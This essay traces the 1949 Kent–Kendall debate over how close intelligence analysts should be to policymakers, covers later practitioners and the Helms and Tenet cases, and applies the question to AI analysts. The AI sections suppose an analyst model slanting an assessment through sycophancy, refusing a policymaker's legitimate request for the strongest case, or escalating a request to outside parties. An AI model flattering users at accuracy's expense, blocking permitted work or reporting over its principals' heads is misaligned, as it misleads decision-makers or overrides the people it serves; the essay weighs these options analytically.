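# The Kent–Kendall debate on how close analysts should be to policymakers, applied to AI analysts

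## What Kent and Kendall disagreed about in 1949

An intelligence analyst is an official who studies foreign countries and events, using secret and public sources, and writes judgments about them for the people who run a government's foreign and defence policy. These judgments are called assessments. Examples are that a neighbour's army is preparing to attack, or that a president will probably stay in office through the year. The policymaker is the official who receives the assessment and decides what to do. Older texts call the analyst the "producer" and the policymaker the "consumer". An AI analyst is an AI system that drafts or delivers assessments, alone or under a human analyst.

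Policymakers often hope for a particular answer. A minister who has staked a career on sanctions would rather not read that they are failing. Politicization means slanting an assessment to fit a policy preference, so that it favours a conclusion more than the evidence does. The policymaker may press for a different conclusion, or the analyst may guess what would please the policymaker and write it unasked. One protection is distance, which means separating analysts from policymakers in organisation, in daily contact and in knowledge of what the policymakers want to achieve. But analysts who know little about a decision tend to write little that helps anyone make it, and busy officials stop reading them.

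In 1949 Sherman Kent and Willmoore Kendall, two American academics who had worked in intelligence, published opposing views of this trade-off, Kent in a book and Kendall in a hostile review of it. Practitioners still argue in their terms. *Action Memorandum* (McLaughlin, 2009), a list of basic truths for a new American administration, quotes Kent on the relationship between intelligence and the people who use it.

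### Kent's bargain

Kent was teaching history at Yale in 1941 when, at 37, he joined the research branch of what became the Office of Strategic Services (OSS), the wartime forerunner of the CIA. His unit was proudest of a study for the 1942 invasion of North Africa, which the scholars worked around the clock to put together from the holdings of the Library of Congress. When the OSS closed in 1945, its research staff of about 1,500 moved to the State Department, which soon divided them among its regional policy bureaus, under the direct command of the assistant secretaries. Kent resigned in mid-1946 and began a book. Jack Davis, a CIA analyst who had served under Kent, tells this history in *The Kent-Kendall Debate of 1949*. It explains much about the argument that followed, because Kent had already watched policymakers absorb an independent research staff.

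The last chapter of Kent's *Strategic Intelligence for American World Policy* (1949) deals with the producers and consumers of intelligence. Kent starts from the premise that governments pay for intelligence in order to act on it, so intelligence that policymakers ignore, for whatever reason, is useless. But in his view analysts do not set objectives, draft policy, make plans or run operations. They stand behind the people who do, "with the book open at the right page", and point to the stubborn fact those people may be neglecting. If asked, they work through the alternative courses of action without saying which to choose.

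To do this they need what Kent called guidance, which means being told what policymakers need and plan. The CIA's *The Content of Intelligence*, a condensed version of the book for training staff, keeps his example of a road contractor. Asking the contractor how hard it is to build a road is no use unless he knows which two points it will connect, how much traffic it will carry and how heavy the vehicles will be. Once he knows, he surveys the ground and comes back with a price. If it is too high, he and the customer bargain over lanes, gradients and surfaces, and by the end each understands a fair amount of the other's business. Kent wanted intelligence to work like that, and he thought it seldom did, least of all on the gravest questions. Guidance makes assessments more relevant, meaning that they bear more directly on decisions the policymaker actually faces.

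Kent gave several reasons why policymakers' guidance to analysts fails. One is secrecy: a planner who needs a single fact about Java, and fears that naming it would reveal the plan, asks for everything about Java. The analysts then produce an encyclopedia that may leave out the one fact the planner needed. Policymakers also resent analysts, because policymakers bear the consequences of a bad estimate and analysts mostly do not. Kent wagered that the intelligence officer of the Light Brigade, the British cavalry unit that charged the Russian guns at Balaclava, was high on the list of survivors. Finally, analysts who never learn why a request was made stop caring whether their answer is useful.

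Some commanders also deliberately told their intelligence officers little about their own forces and plans. They reasoned that an officer who knew his own side's strength would start to foresee victory or defeat, and that hope or fear would then colour his estimate of the enemy. Kent could see why this appealed to a commander, but he sympathised with the officer, who might work as hard as he liked and still produce something useless.

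Kent's case against closeness starts with practical problems. Policy offices borrow good analysts for other duties and do not give them back, and they use up the rest on small factual queries. Analysts scattered among different offices also stop checking one another's work. Kent thought good administration could ease these problems, but not a further one. People who must get something done settle early on a favoured course, often before they know the relevant facts. The preference hardens into a "view", then a "position" and a "line", and with time and opposition it becomes what Kent here called policy, which is much more modest than the official policy of the United States. He could not see how human nature would let analysts who answer to such people avoid eventually pleading their case. He called the result *kämpfende Wissenschaft*, a Nazi phrase for scholarship that fights for the aims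 of the state.

His evidence for this was observation and anecdote. He noted that even analysts who worked apart from policymakers had split into camps, for and against Tito in Yugoslavia and for and against aid to China, while reading much the same material. He inferred that control by a policy office would make matters worse. He may have been right, but the example also shows that separation alone does not keep analysts impartial.

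Kent argued against closeness but, Davis reports, conceded that intelligence stood to lose more from being too far from policy than from being too close. *Sherman Kent's Final Thoughts on Analyst-Policymaker Relations* (Davis 2003) repeats this ranking. The CIA's training version reverses it. The reversal looks like a condensing error, because the next passage is a warning not to dismiss the danger of closeness too readily, which would be odd if closeness were the greater danger. Kent still warned that merging analysts into policy offices "may prove too heroic a cure for both disease and patient".

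Kent settled on a compromise, which Davis calls the bargain of the book. He proposed keeping intelligence administratively and substantively separate from its consumers, while trying every known device to make each side familiar with the other's organisation. The separation protects integrity, but the effort at familiarity has to be constant because, in Kent's view, the relationship decays as soon as anyone stops working at it.

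The bargain does not guarantee that anyone listens. Kent retold a children's story in which a medicine man warns the assembled chiefs of defeat, but the supreme commander prefers a happier reading of the same vision and orders the march for the next day. Policymakers are free to reject a finding, and Kent thought they should be, since analysts make mistakes. But he also saw that this freedom could lead analysts to conclude that there is no sense in forwarding anything that contradicts a policymaker's preconceptions, and he thought that intelligence would then have ceased to exist. Influence, the effect of an assessment on a decision, therefore requires that the analyst have access, which means being consulted and told enough to give a useful answer, and that the policymaker believe the answer.

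### Kendall's objections

Kendall was a political scientist who had run Latin American research at the State Department for some months in 1946 and then did similar work at the CIA's immediate predecessor. By the autumn of 1947 he too was teaching at Yale. He published his review, *The Function of Intelligence* (1949), in *World Politics*. He praised Kent for describing intelligence work in enough detail for a public debate to begin on its place in a democracy. But he predicted that even if officials adopted all of Kent's proposals, the improvement would be very small.

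Kendall's best-known charge was that American intelligence had a "compulsive preoccupation with prediction". After Pearl Harbor, it had come to treat surprise as its characteristic failure, and Kendall mocked officials who were ashamed that they had not told the Secretary of State the day and hour of a revolt in Colombia. In this view, he wrote, the course of events is a tape already printed inside a machine, and the analyst tells the planners how it reads. The charge stuck to Kent, and *Beacon and Warning* (2018) notes the irony that the man who did most to develop the American government's ability to predict the future was a historian by training and temperament.

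Kendall wanted analysts to help leaders change the course of events, and in a footnote he distinguished two kinds of prediction. An absolute prediction is a flat statement that something will happen: "General DeGaulle will come to power this day six months." (Charles de Gaulle, France's wartime leader, was then out of office.) In a contingent prediction, the analyst identifies the factors that will determine whether and when de Gaulle comes to power, and explains how outside action could influence each one. Suppose, for illustration, that the factors were the price of bread and the unity of the governing coalition. The absolute prediction gives an American policymaker a date to prepare for. In the contingent one, the analyst might add that grain shipments would lower the price, that open American pressure would probably split the coalition, and that the coalition's unity matters more than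 the price of bread.

Readers sometimes soften the distinction. Brown (2020), in *What If Sherman Kent Was Wrong?*, takes contingent prediction to cover cases where an outcome depends on several interacting variables. The definition in Kendall's footnote is stricter, because outsiders must be able to influence the factors. An analyst therefore needs a fair idea of what the American government can do to write a contingent prediction for it.

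This led to Kendall's second complaint, that Kent's analysts studied foreign countries and left American politics to others. Their research had to stop at the three-mile limit (the edge of territorial waters) even when the question they were studying extended into the United States. Kendall wrote that their reports therefore never considered any American policy except the one already in force, since the alternatives counted as domestic matters. His criticism describes the practice of the day better than it describes Kent's text, which does have analysts explore alternative courses. Still, Kent has them do so at the policymaker's request, while Kendall would have had them raise the alternatives themselves.

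Kendall also thought Kent was writing for the wrong readers. Kent's analysts served planners in the middle of the bureaucracy, such as George Kennan's policy planning staff at the State Department. Kendall thought the crucial task was to reach the "politically responsible laymen" who answer to voters, and to inform the pictures of the world they use to make decisions. He opposed an overly powerful presidency, and Davis reads him as wanting intelligence to serve the leaders of Congress as well.

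Kendall's last criticism was that Kent's conception of research was "crassly empirical", a historian's habit of collecting documents and hoping that a pattern would emerge. Kendall would have recruited many analysts for their training in social theory, as economists and sociologists understood theory, and given them far fewer documents to read. They would get the facts that mattered about a developing situation by telephone from the field. He also thought secret sources were overvalued. In a footnote, he asks whether someone running a French intelligence agency who wanted to know what goes on in the United States would first take out an airmail subscription to the *New York Times* or send four agents to hand out money in Washington.

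Kent and Kendall agreed that analysts needed guidance from policymakers and were not getting it on major foreign policy decisions, but they disagreed about how to obtain it. Kent wanted analysts to stay separate and keep asking for the guidance, which he thought they needed to produce relevant work. Kendall, on Davis's reading, thought policymakers would never open up to analysts who gave them so little in return, so analysts had to offer something useful first.

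None of the charges in Davis's account, however, answers Kent's point about human nature. Kent expected a staff to drift into advocacy if it knew its leader's goals and spent its days finding ways for the leader to influence events. Suppose the leader has already decided to send the grain. An analyst who writes that grain shipments would barely change the outcome is then openly contradicting the policy, whereas an analyst writing an unconditional forecast might never have had to mention it. Contingent prediction makes analysis more useful, but it also creates more occasions when someone might want the analysis slanted.

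### Whether there was a debate

"The Kent-Kendall debate" is mostly a name that later readers gave to a book and its review. Davis looked for a real contest between Kent and Kendall but found too little evidence of one. The two men exchanged views at least occasionally in Washington and New Haven. Kent thanked Kendall in his preface for reading the manuscript, but the surviving drafts of the chapter on producers and consumers show no major changes, and Kent never took the review into account in his later publications. He kept a torn-out copy of it, on which he mocked a reference to experience as an intelligence "official".

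Davis concludes that Kendall was almost alone in his view, and at least one acquaintance called his mixing of the two roles "irresponsible". Washington in the late 1940s was arguing about what kind of central agency to build and how it should relate to the departments' own intelligence staffs. Relations with policymakers were a side issue, and those who favoured a strong agency had reason to play down its influence on policy, because critics already feared that it would grow too powerful. There is therefore reason to be wary of treating 1949 as a test that one doctrine won. Kent had institutional backing, since he ran the CIA's Office of National Estimates from 1952 to 1967, while Kendall left little sign of further interest in the subject.

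Kent wanted some separation between analysts and policymakers, but in his 1949 book he treated isolation as the worse danger and wanted analysts to know the policymaker's mind. Several later accounts reduce his view to separation. Pherson and Pherson, in a textbook chapter, list him among those who think the best way to avoid politicization is to keep analyst and policymaker apart. fp21, in a proposal for reform, credits him with the model of a "firewall" between the two. Brown quotes Kent on the need to know policymakers' minds, yet still sums up his model as a strict separation of analysts from policymaking. A book review that CIA (2026) published also links Kent's approach to keeping a distance from the policymaker as a guard against politicization.

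The simplification has some basis. Kent leaned further towards independence later in his career, and many CIA officers remembered him that way. Even the book quotes a passage in which the journalist Walter Lippmann urges governments to separate the staff that investigates from the staff that executes as completely as possible, with different recruitment, heads and, where possible, funds. In a footnote to *The Function of Intelligence*, Kendall found it curious that Kent quoted, with evident approval, a passage urging the reverse of what Kent had said elsewhere.

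### Three kinds of closeness

Brown similarly complains that telling analysts to be both close and distant, to know policymakers' minds without influencing their plans, sounds more like a Zen riddle than a practical policy. Separating the three meanings of "close" removes much of the difficulty.

Analysts can be close to policymakers in three ways. The first is organisational, and depends on who hires, promotes, pays and can dismiss them. The second is knowledge of the policymaker's aims, including the plans under discussion, the options still open and the political limits on them. The third is willingness to bend conclusions to suit the policymaker. Kent wanted analysts to be organisationally distant from policymakers but to know their aims well, and he wanted no bending of conclusions. Kendall wanted analysts to know even more, including about domestic politics, and to have a role so close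 to the leader's purposes that Davis compares it to that of the directors on the staff of the National Security Council, the president's own foreign policy office. Kendall did not ask for slanted conclusions either.

They still differ over what makes analysts bend their judgement to suit policy. Kent believed that organisational closeness does this, through loyalty, shared prejudice and the pressure to get on with the job. The commanders who hid their plans from their own intelligence officers believed that merely knowing the plans could do it. Kendall's programme works only if analysts can know a great deal about policymakers' plans without bending their judgement.

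The same three things take different forms for an AI analyst. Its organisational place depends on who buys the system, who writes its standing instructions and who can replace it. A model that a ministry configures for its own use sits inside that ministry, in Kent's sense, even if an outside company built it. Its knowledge of aims depends on which documents and conversations it receives, and a ministry can supply these without changing the system's organisational place. Its willingness to bend depends heavily on training. An AI model has no pension to protect and no office colleagues, so Kent's reasons for expecting drift may not apply. But AI models have their own weakness, sycophancy, which is the tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. Sycophancy could bend an assessment even without an organisational tie, because the person asking has revealed a preference.

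Suppose a policymaker asks an AI analyst to write that a rebel movement will collapse within months, when the evidence supports only that the movement is losing ground. Suppose also that the system recognises this as a request to slant the analysis. That is a large assumption, because honest requests for bolder wording or a shorter text can look much the same. The system could then respond in four ways. It could caveat the paper, discussing collapse but stating how weak the evidence for it is. It could flag the problem by telling the requester that the wording goes beyond the evidence. It could refuse to write the claim. Or it could escalate by telling someone else, such as a supervisor, an inspector or the company that supplies the model.

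The four can be combined, and they differ in whom they inform. A caveat reaches everyone who reads the assessment, unless someone deletes it first. A flag or a refusal informs only the person who made the request, who may then rephrase it or take it to another system. Escalation brings in a third party the requester did not choose, so it is the strongest check and the most likely to feel like a betrayal.

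Kent's two requirements conflict here. He wrote that an analyst who lacks the policymaker's confidence "cannot serve", but an analyst who yields to the policymaker has nothing useful to offer. Does an AI analyst lose the access and trust that give its work any influence if it refuses to slant an assessment, or reports the request? If it might, how close should it be to the policymaker, both in where it works and in what it knows, to stay useful without learning to slant its assessments?

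## What practitioners have said about closeness since 1949

Since the early 1980s, most American practitioners who have published on this question have wanted analysts closer to policymakers, and several panels that studied American intelligence have agreed. In the twenty years before that, most CIA analysts seem to have wanted more distance. By 2026, worries about political pressure had returned. Almost nobody on either side defends slanted conclusions, but the two sides disagree about how much contact analysts can have with policymakers before it starts to slant their conclusions.

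### From Eisenhower's meetings to Gates's reforms

Davis, who joined the CIA in the 1950s, thought Kent's 1949 doctrine came closest to working in that decade. President Eisenhower made national security policy in regular meetings of the National Security Council (NSC), and the briefing books for those meetings took account of National Intelligence Estimates, the formal papers that Kent's office produced. An official who expected the president to know what was in an estimate had a reason to read it, and to tell the analysts what he knew before they wrote it. Personal ties also helped. For part of the decade, the CIA's head of analysis and the State Department's head of policy planning, who had been at Harvard law school together, shared the drive to work.

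President Kennedy worked less formally, and analysis often reached him too late. Ray Cline, who ran CIA analysis in the 1960s, said that policymaking under Eisenhower had been like American football, with a part for the analysts in every huddle, while under Kennedy it was like basketball, where the players never stop moving. In the same years the CIA moved from central Washington to suburban Virginia, which increased the social distance between analysts and policymakers. Many analysts did not mind. According to Davis, they had become more specialised and inward-looking, and they trusted that good work would attract attention on its own.

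President Nixon and Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, often bypassed the CIA's judgments. *Politicization and Advantage* (Warner, 2019) attributes this to Nixon's distrust of the agency rather than to its distance from him. Kissinger recalled that Nixon saw the CIA as a refuge for Ivy League liberals who passed off their own policy preferences as objective analysis. In at least one case Nixon had grounds for suspicion. Until mid-1970 CIA economists wrongly argued that Cambodia's ruler would not let North Vietnam ship arms through the port of Sihanoukville. A later CIA history found that some of the analysts had been determined not to give the military an excuse to widen the war into Cambodia. Their distance from the White House did not stop them from slanting their work towards their own preferences.

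Kent grew more wary of contact with policymakers. He told a colleague that analysts who "go downtown", meaning to the policy offices, would turn into advocates and begin to serve power. In his last published words on the subject, he imagined intelligence officers with three wishes: to know everything, to be believed, and to influence policy for the good. He warned that those who wish for influence first come to seem like an unwelcome extra voice on policy and can end up with no influence. Those who put knowing and being believed first may find that influence follows. Kent said this had happened many times, but this was his impression from long experience and is hard to check.

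In lectures between 1971 and 1973, Kent was less categorical. In his notes, which Davis found among his papers, the right distance depends on the task. Kent thought warnings failed because analysts and policymakers were too far apart. A warning is complete only when the policymaker hears it, believes it and acts on it, and acting on even a minor crisis might occupy a hundred officials. Analysts dread missing something, so they warn too often, and policymakers learn to discount the warnings. Kent's main remedy was for the two sides to talk more. But when analysts judged an adversary's intentions, he thought their thinking was sometimes too close to that of policymakers, so neither side noticed evidence against a view they shared.

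His best example was the estimate of September 1962, which said that the Soviet Union would probably not put offensive missiles in Cuba. After American aircraft photographed the missiles, Kent asked the government's four leading experts on the Soviet Union whether they had believed the estimate, and all four said they had. Brown draws the opposite lesson, arguing that Kent's analysts misread Moscow because they stood too far from policymaking to see how threatening American moves such as the missiles in Turkey looked. In *The Perils of Politicization*, a 2010 chapter that draws on his 28 years at the CIA, Pillar writes that policy preferences were at work in the estimate, because the officials who issued it knew that a contrary judgment would be unwelcome to an administration that had publicly played down the danger. Famous cases will not settle how close analysts should be if one failure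 can support all three diagnoses.

Robert Gates, who ran CIA analysis from 1982 to 1986, argued strongly for bringing analysts closer to policymakers. He had served on the NSC staff in the 1970s, and he complained that the agency's analysts understood foreign governments but not their own. He wanted every assessment to explain what its judgments meant for American policy and preferably identify an opportunity or threat that its particular readers faced. He wrote that analysts had to be "down in the trenches with the policymakers" to produce anything relevant or timely.

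Many analysts resisted what Gates wanted, partly because they preferred to keep doing what they knew and partly on principle. Davis was then teaching a course that Gates and the CIA's director had commissioned, and his students, who were experienced analysts and first-line supervisors, regularly cited Kent against Gates. They meant Kent's later views, since much of what Gates wanted was already in the 1949 book. By the early 1990s, practice had changed less than doctrine. Analysts were writing far more memoranda on request and briefing more officials in person, but they still seldom did what Kendall had wanted, which was to point out what the United States could change.

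### The case for more contact

The public and private panels that studied American intelligence in the 1990s mostly sided with Gates. Davis's 2002 review of five of their reports, *Improving CIA Analytic Performance*, gives most of the detail. A commission that Congress set up under Harold Brown, a former defense secretary, accepted that analysts who know their customers' preferences may conform to them, consciously or not. It called this problem "real, but manageable" and judged irrelevance the greater danger. A task force of the Council on Foreign Relations, a New York think tank, also thought irrelevance was arguably the bigger problem.

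The panels were not independent of one another. When the commission made its point about irrelevance, it agreed with Davis, a witness who had said that an analyst in no danger of politicization was probably not doing the job. Davis also belonged to the group behind another of the five reports. Two former intelligence chiefs sat on both the Council's task force and a third panel.

Davis had set out his reasons in 1995 in *Facts, Findings, Forecasts, and Fortune-telling*. Keeping analysts away from policymaking to protect their integrity "will not do", he wrote, because officials ignore analysts who do not help them and Congress eventually stops paying for such analysts. He relied instead on method, saying that analysts should show their evidence, name the assumptions an argument depends on, and say what would prove them wrong. If a president wants to attempt something against long odds, they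 should state the odds and then help to shorten them. Davis also thought that policymakers have a stake in accurate premises because they want to succeed. That argument is persuasive for an official who is still choosing what to do, but weaker for one who has already chosen and now needs support in public.

Writing from inside the CIA, Medina (2002) argued in *What To Do When Traditional Models Fail* that the agency was still working as if information were scarce. When the CIA asked readers of its daily bulletin for senior officials what other daily intelligence they read, almost half volunteered that they often read raw reports, the unprocessed material from which analysts work, so analysts were telling them things they already knew. About 70 percent of the bulletin's articles dealt mostly with political developments, but only about a third of the memos answering senior officials' own questions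 did, so analysts were writing about politics more than officials were asking about it.

Medina then distinguished neutrality from integrity, a distinction that later writers often repeat. Neutrality means standing apart from the customer and claiming to see the truth without bias. Integrity means giving the most complete answer to the customer's question, even if the customer will dislike it. An analyst who picks topics to suit a policymaker gives up some neutrality but can keep all of her integrity. Medina wrote that an analyst forced to choose between detachment and impact on policy must choose impact. This leaves out the harder choice an analyst faces when the honest answer would lose her that impact.

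Steven Ward, another CIA officer, replied in the same issue of the agency's journal with *Evolution Beats Revolution in Analysis* (Ward 2002). He doubted that policymakers wanted analysts so close, since officials guard their plans from rival departments much as generals guard theirs from the enemy. He also noted that after the attacks of September 2001 senior officials had flooded analysts with requests for the plain updates that Medina thought outdated. He challenged people who said that everything had changed to "prove it". His own evidence was not much stronger than Medina's. Over the years he had asked policymakers about the daily publication, and virtually none said that it had directly affected a decision, though more than a few thought it had influenced the tone of debate.

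By 2010 some reformers wanted to replace the written product with conversation. In *Synthesizing with Clients, Not Analyzing for Customers*, Kerbel and Olcott observe that the fear of closeness seems to have come entirely from analysts, with no sign that early Cold War policymakers shared it. They blame Kent for the "firewall" between analysts and policymakers, but they also quote a 1948 letter in which he urged the CIA to send an analyst to NSC staff discussions. In their model, analysts would ask officials what they wanted to accomplish, much as a librarian asks questions to find out what a reader really needs. They would then test possible policies together in private. The analyst would accept the policymaker's goal as legitimate and argue, strenuously if necessary, about how to reach it.

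Their main example is a story told by Thomas Fingar, who worked in the State Department's intelligence bureau when Madeleine Albright was Secretary of State. After he briefed her on new information about a Middle Eastern country, she asked what she should do about it. He said he was an analyst and did not do policy. She replied that she did not do analysis, and asked again. He objected that he knew too little about her objectives. Albright said she was asking because she respected his judgment, and that she might not take his advice. Fingar then explained how he thought she should see the problem and suggested a course of action.

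The story shows that at least one senior policymaker wanted more than an analyst thought it proper to give. It shows less about how analysts get that close to a policymaker, because Albright already trusted Fingar and that trust led to the closer conversation. She was also asking for his honest opinion, so the exchange didn't test whether he would have slanted it.

Kerbel and Olcott also quote Paul Miller, who had worked on Afghanistan at the NSC. Miller found many intelligence products "irrelevant and wasted" because they competed badly with newspaper headlines and with what officials knew from experience. His colleagues wanted quick facts and short gut-checks. He never heard a White House official complain that a paper had crossed the line into recommending policy, though some came close. His account is useful evidence of what officials wanted, but officials who benefit from a practice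 are poor judges of whether it distorts the analysis.

Kerbel and Olcott compare the analyst to a lawyer, who may decline a client without protesting publicly but then no longer works for that client. They say an analyst who refuses "a case" must likewise be ready to give up access to that policymaker. They think this loss is bearable because many other policymakers in the government need help.

A decade later Brown argued that early contact might even reduce politicization. He thought officials usually abuse intelligence after making a decision, by picking out whatever supports it, and that analysts involved from the start could help them reach better conclusions before then. He considered objectivity necessary but relevance "mandatory", and wanted agencies to treat the trusted analyst, more than the paper, as their product. Brown is not an independent source either, since Medina confirmed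 in a podcast from Janes, a defence-intelligence publisher, that an article the two later wrote together began when he discovered her 2002 essay.

None of these writers could show that closer analysts had more influence, because hardly anyone had measured it. In 1976 a Senate committee found that evaluation of intelligence by its consumers was "virtually non-existent". More than thirty years later Kerbel and Olcott wrote that most analytic offices closely guarded any figures they had on how many of their products were used, and for what. The witnesses are also nearly all American. One of the 1996 panels recommended the British system, in which policy officials help to write and approve assessments, but its recommendation doesn't show how well that system works in Britain. The testimony shows that many policymakers found distant analysis useless, but not how much more useful closeness would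 have made it, or how much less accurate.

### How preferences reach an assessment

Pillar agrees that services usually resolve the argument in favour of closeness. He thinks its advocates underrate the danger because people picture politicization as policymakers pressing analysts to change their conclusions. Policymakers seldom try that, and analysts resist it fairly well, because everyone knows it is improper. Most politicization happens without such pressure. Analysts learn what policymakers want to hear from meetings, from the reception of earlier papers and, above all, from public speeches. Pillar argues that merely knowing this can change an analyst's judgment, because those policymakers are at the top of the hierarchy in which analysts work. Managers question an unwelcome draft harder than a welcome one, and analysts adjust what they write, or stop writing papers that will be attacked.

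Slight pressure is often enough to sway analysts, because the evidence on most intelligence questions is thin. In August 1964 analysts at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, had to decide from murky intercepts whether North Vietnamese boats had attacked American destroyers for a second time in the Gulf of Tonkin. An NSA historian later called it an "analytic coin toss". The Johnson administration wanted to announce an attack and the analysts reported one, but later research suggests that they were wrong. Nobody can prove that the administration's preference influenced them. Pillar admits that such influence can almost never be proved, because nobody can know what analysts would have concluded in a different political climate. His theory is hard to refute for the same reason.

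If Pillar is right, keeping analysts out of meetings removes only part of the problem, because analysts, human or AI, can still learn what policymakers want from their speeches. But his account requires analysts both to know what policymakers want and to answer to a boss. An AI system has no career to protect, so experiments would have to test whether that knowledge alone would sway it.

Pillar also describes the risks analysts take by being honest. An official who dislikes an assessment may accuse the analysts of not being team players, shut them out of discussions or have them removed. Because "annoying the policymaker once makes it riskier to annoy him again," a service has to choose which disagreements to pursue. Pillar thinks that American analysts who had fought over Iraq's supposed links to al-Qaida before the 2003 invasion were then less willing to raise doubts about Iraq's weapons.

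The political scientist Richard Betts tries to say which adjustments are acceptable. Warner quotes him as approving of "presentation and packaging" that engages policymakers' concerns, while insisting that policy must never determine the judgment itself. This rule is sensible but hard to apply. Pillar notes that "X is true, except for these points" and "X is false, except for those" can contain the same judgment and leave opposite impressions. Suppose an analyst believes that sanctions have hurt a country's shipping but not its oil sales. A paper that opens with shipping and leaves oil to a late paragraph keeps that judgment intact, but a busy minister who doesn't read that far will believe that the sanctions work.

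Recent reports put more weight on political pressure from above. Outside the Beltway's *Politicizing Intelligence* (2026) quotes Shane Harris of *The Atlantic* on an annual survey by the CIA's ombudsman for analytic integrity, who handles complaints about slanted analysis. According to people who described the results to Harris, the number of employees worried about political influence on analysis has risen significantly since Donald Trump returned to office. The survey is voluntary and unpublished, and Harris could not establish how many people answered. Curlee (2026), in *What They Want to Hear*, argues that analysts are learning from firings and revoked security clearances that only silence is safe. This weakens Kerbel and Olcott's reassurance, because an analyst who has lost one policymaker's favour can look for another client only if they still have a clearance.

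### What a policymaker may ask for

Davis thought that Kent's and Kendall's doctrines were "not mutually exclusive". Analysts could remain scholars by profession and still spend a year or two working in a policy office, as some already did, or even a week or a day when the need was great. He accepted this only if nobody presented their policy work as an intelligence assessment. He also kept some of Kent's reasons for separation, namely that an independent service gives rival policymakers a common set of facts to argue from and that Congress is more likely to trust it.

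*Analytic Professionalism and the Policymaking Process* (Davis 2003), published in October 2003 at the height of the argument over Iraq's weapons, set out working rules for analysts and policymakers. A policymaker may reject a judgment, or ask analysts to recheck the evidence or reconsider how confident they are. The policymaker may also commission the best case for a different conclusion, as long as the analysts' own conclusion stays attached, and may tell analysts to stop asking whether a policy will work and start asking how to make it work. But no policymaker may force analysts to change a judgment or say they are more confident than they are. Davis knew that repeated requests to reconsider can wear a judgment down, and he warned analysts against giving in to them, but also against refusing to change their minds out of pride. When criticism turned into plain political force, he wanted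 analysts to report it through their managers to the CIA's director.

Under these rules, some requests that look like slanting are legitimate. A policymaker who asks for the strongest case that a rebel movement will collapse is entitled to it, provided that the analyst also states their own view in the paper. An AI analyst that refused would lose relevance without protecting anyone from a false belief. When a policymaker does try to coerce an analyst, Davis advises the analyst to stand by the judgment and take the matter to someone inside the agency with the standing to confront the policymaker.

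The current American rules ask analysts to be both objective and relevant. *Analytic Standards* (2015), also known as Intelligence Community Directive 203, comes from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the country's intelligence agencies. It says that "the force of preference for a particular policy" must not influence analytic judgments. It also tells analysts to keep up with their customers' activities and schedules, and to address matters relevant to them, including factors that affect "opportunities for action", which is close to what Kendall wanted. It does not say how much contact analysts should have with policymakers. It also defines terms of likelihood, so that "likely" means 55 to 80 percent and "very likely" means 80 to 95 percent. These definitions make some of the small shifts that Pillar describes easier to see, but the directive does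 not address which finding should come first.

The standards date from 2007. According to the government's page, *IC Analytic Standards*, the director approved revised versions in January 2015 and June 2023. The directive calls the changes to its 2015 text technical amendments. One gave the ombuds, who hears complaints about bias and politicization, an independent post, and another requires analysts to train in the standards every year.

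An analyst who objects to a slanted paper must normally complain within the agency first, and can go to the ombuds if that fails or would expose the analyst's identity. The standards cover every analytic product, so they would apply to a paper that an AI analyst drafted. ODNI's complaints procedure is for analysts who might fear reprisal, and has no provision for software that detects a problem. Unless an agency added one, the human analyst in charge of the system would have to make the complaint and face any consequences.

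## What happened to intelligence officials who softened or held firm

Officials who tone down a finding often do it to keep being consulted. Rovner, a political scientist, calls this soft politicization in *The Danger of Politicized Intelligence after a Nuclear Deal*. An intelligence chief may weaken a conclusion, or present several readings of the evidence as equally plausible when they are not, to avoid a fight with a policymaker. The usual defence is that a quarrel over one subject could end the chief's influence on the many others. Rovner finds little evidence that softening works. His two examples are Richard Helms, who ran the CIA under President Nixon, and George Tenet, who ran it under President George W. Bush.

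Two examples cannot prove that, and even with the best-known officials who held firm, there are only a handful of cases. People remember these cases because something went badly wrong or became public. If a director quietly softened a paragraph and kept his access to the president for five more years, there would be no scandal to study. We also cannot know what would have happened if Helms had held firm in 1969. The cases are more useful for seeing how officials lost access and whether softening or refusing had much to do with it.

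### Helms and the Soviet missile

In 1969 the Nixon administration wanted the Senate to approve a system for shooting down incoming missiles. Its case relied on the SS-9, a large new Soviet missile. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird argued that the SS-9 could help Moscow destroy American missiles in a surprise first strike. Many analysts doubted this. According to Rovner, the administration pressured Helms to exaggerate what the missile could do. Helms intervened to make the published estimates match the administration's public position, and he appeared before Congress alongside Laird.

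The Senate committee that investigated the intelligence agencies in 1975 and 1976 described one of these interventions. A draft estimate contained a paragraph judging that the Soviet Union was unlikely to seek the ability to win with a first strike. One of Laird's assistants told Helms that this contradicted the secretary's public position, and Helms removed the paragraph. The State Department's intelligence bureau restored the judgment in a footnote under its own name.

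Helms later explained that he was "not prepared to stake the Agency's entire position on this one issue". He was convinced that the CIA would have lost the argument anyway and suffered permanent damage. If he was right that Nixon would not have listened, softening the estimate made little difference inside the White House. But the Senate also had to vote on the missile-defence system, and senators had heard Helms support Laird. The system survived that August by the narrowest possible margin.

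Rovner argues that Helms got nothing in return. The White House increasingly left the intelligence agencies out of high-level discussions, and Nixon fired Helms in 1972. The Board of National Estimates, which had reviewed the government's most important assessments since Kent's day, ended in 1973.

Helms's dismissal three years after he softened an estimate in 1969 is only weak evidence that such concessions fail to protect officials. Nixon already distrusted the CIA, so the concession may simply have failed to repair a bad relationship. Helms also refused Nixon something more serious in 1972, when he would not let the CIA pay to help the Watergate burglars. He later believed that Nixon fired him for this. Softening the estimate did not win Nixon over, but openly defying him in 1969 might have gone worse.

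### Tenet and Iraq

Tenet started from a better position. After the September 2001 attacks, he worked hard to restore Bush's confidence in the intelligence agencies, and he regularly briefed the president in person. In 2002 the administration wanted his help making the public case against Iraq. Rovner writes that Tenet knew about analysts' doubts but chose to declassify intelligence that fitted the president's description of Iraq as a "grave and gathering danger". That October, the CIA published a short version of the classified estimate on Iraq's weapons. It left out many of the original's caveats and did not name the agencies that disagreed.

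After invading Iraq in March 2003, American forces found no stockpiles of banned weapons. Policymakers blamed poor analysis, while intelligence officials blamed bullying. Tenet accused administration officials of feeding stories to reporters to shift the blame onto the agencies, and he resigned in 2004. Later that year Congress created a Director of National Intelligence (DNI), who replaced the CIA's director as the president's principal intelligence adviser. *Gradually, and Then Suddenly* (Curlee and Feinberg, 2026) attributes the law that made this change to both the failure to prevent the 2001 attacks and the errors on Iraq. It quotes a Senate staff member who helped draft the law and recalled that many people suspected politicization.

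Tenet lost standing in large part because he was wrong. Most of the agencies sincerely believed that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and if troops had found some, the missing caveats might not have hurt him. But when the claims failed, policymakers who had relied on him wanted someone to blame, and he could not easily point to doubts that he had left out of the published version.

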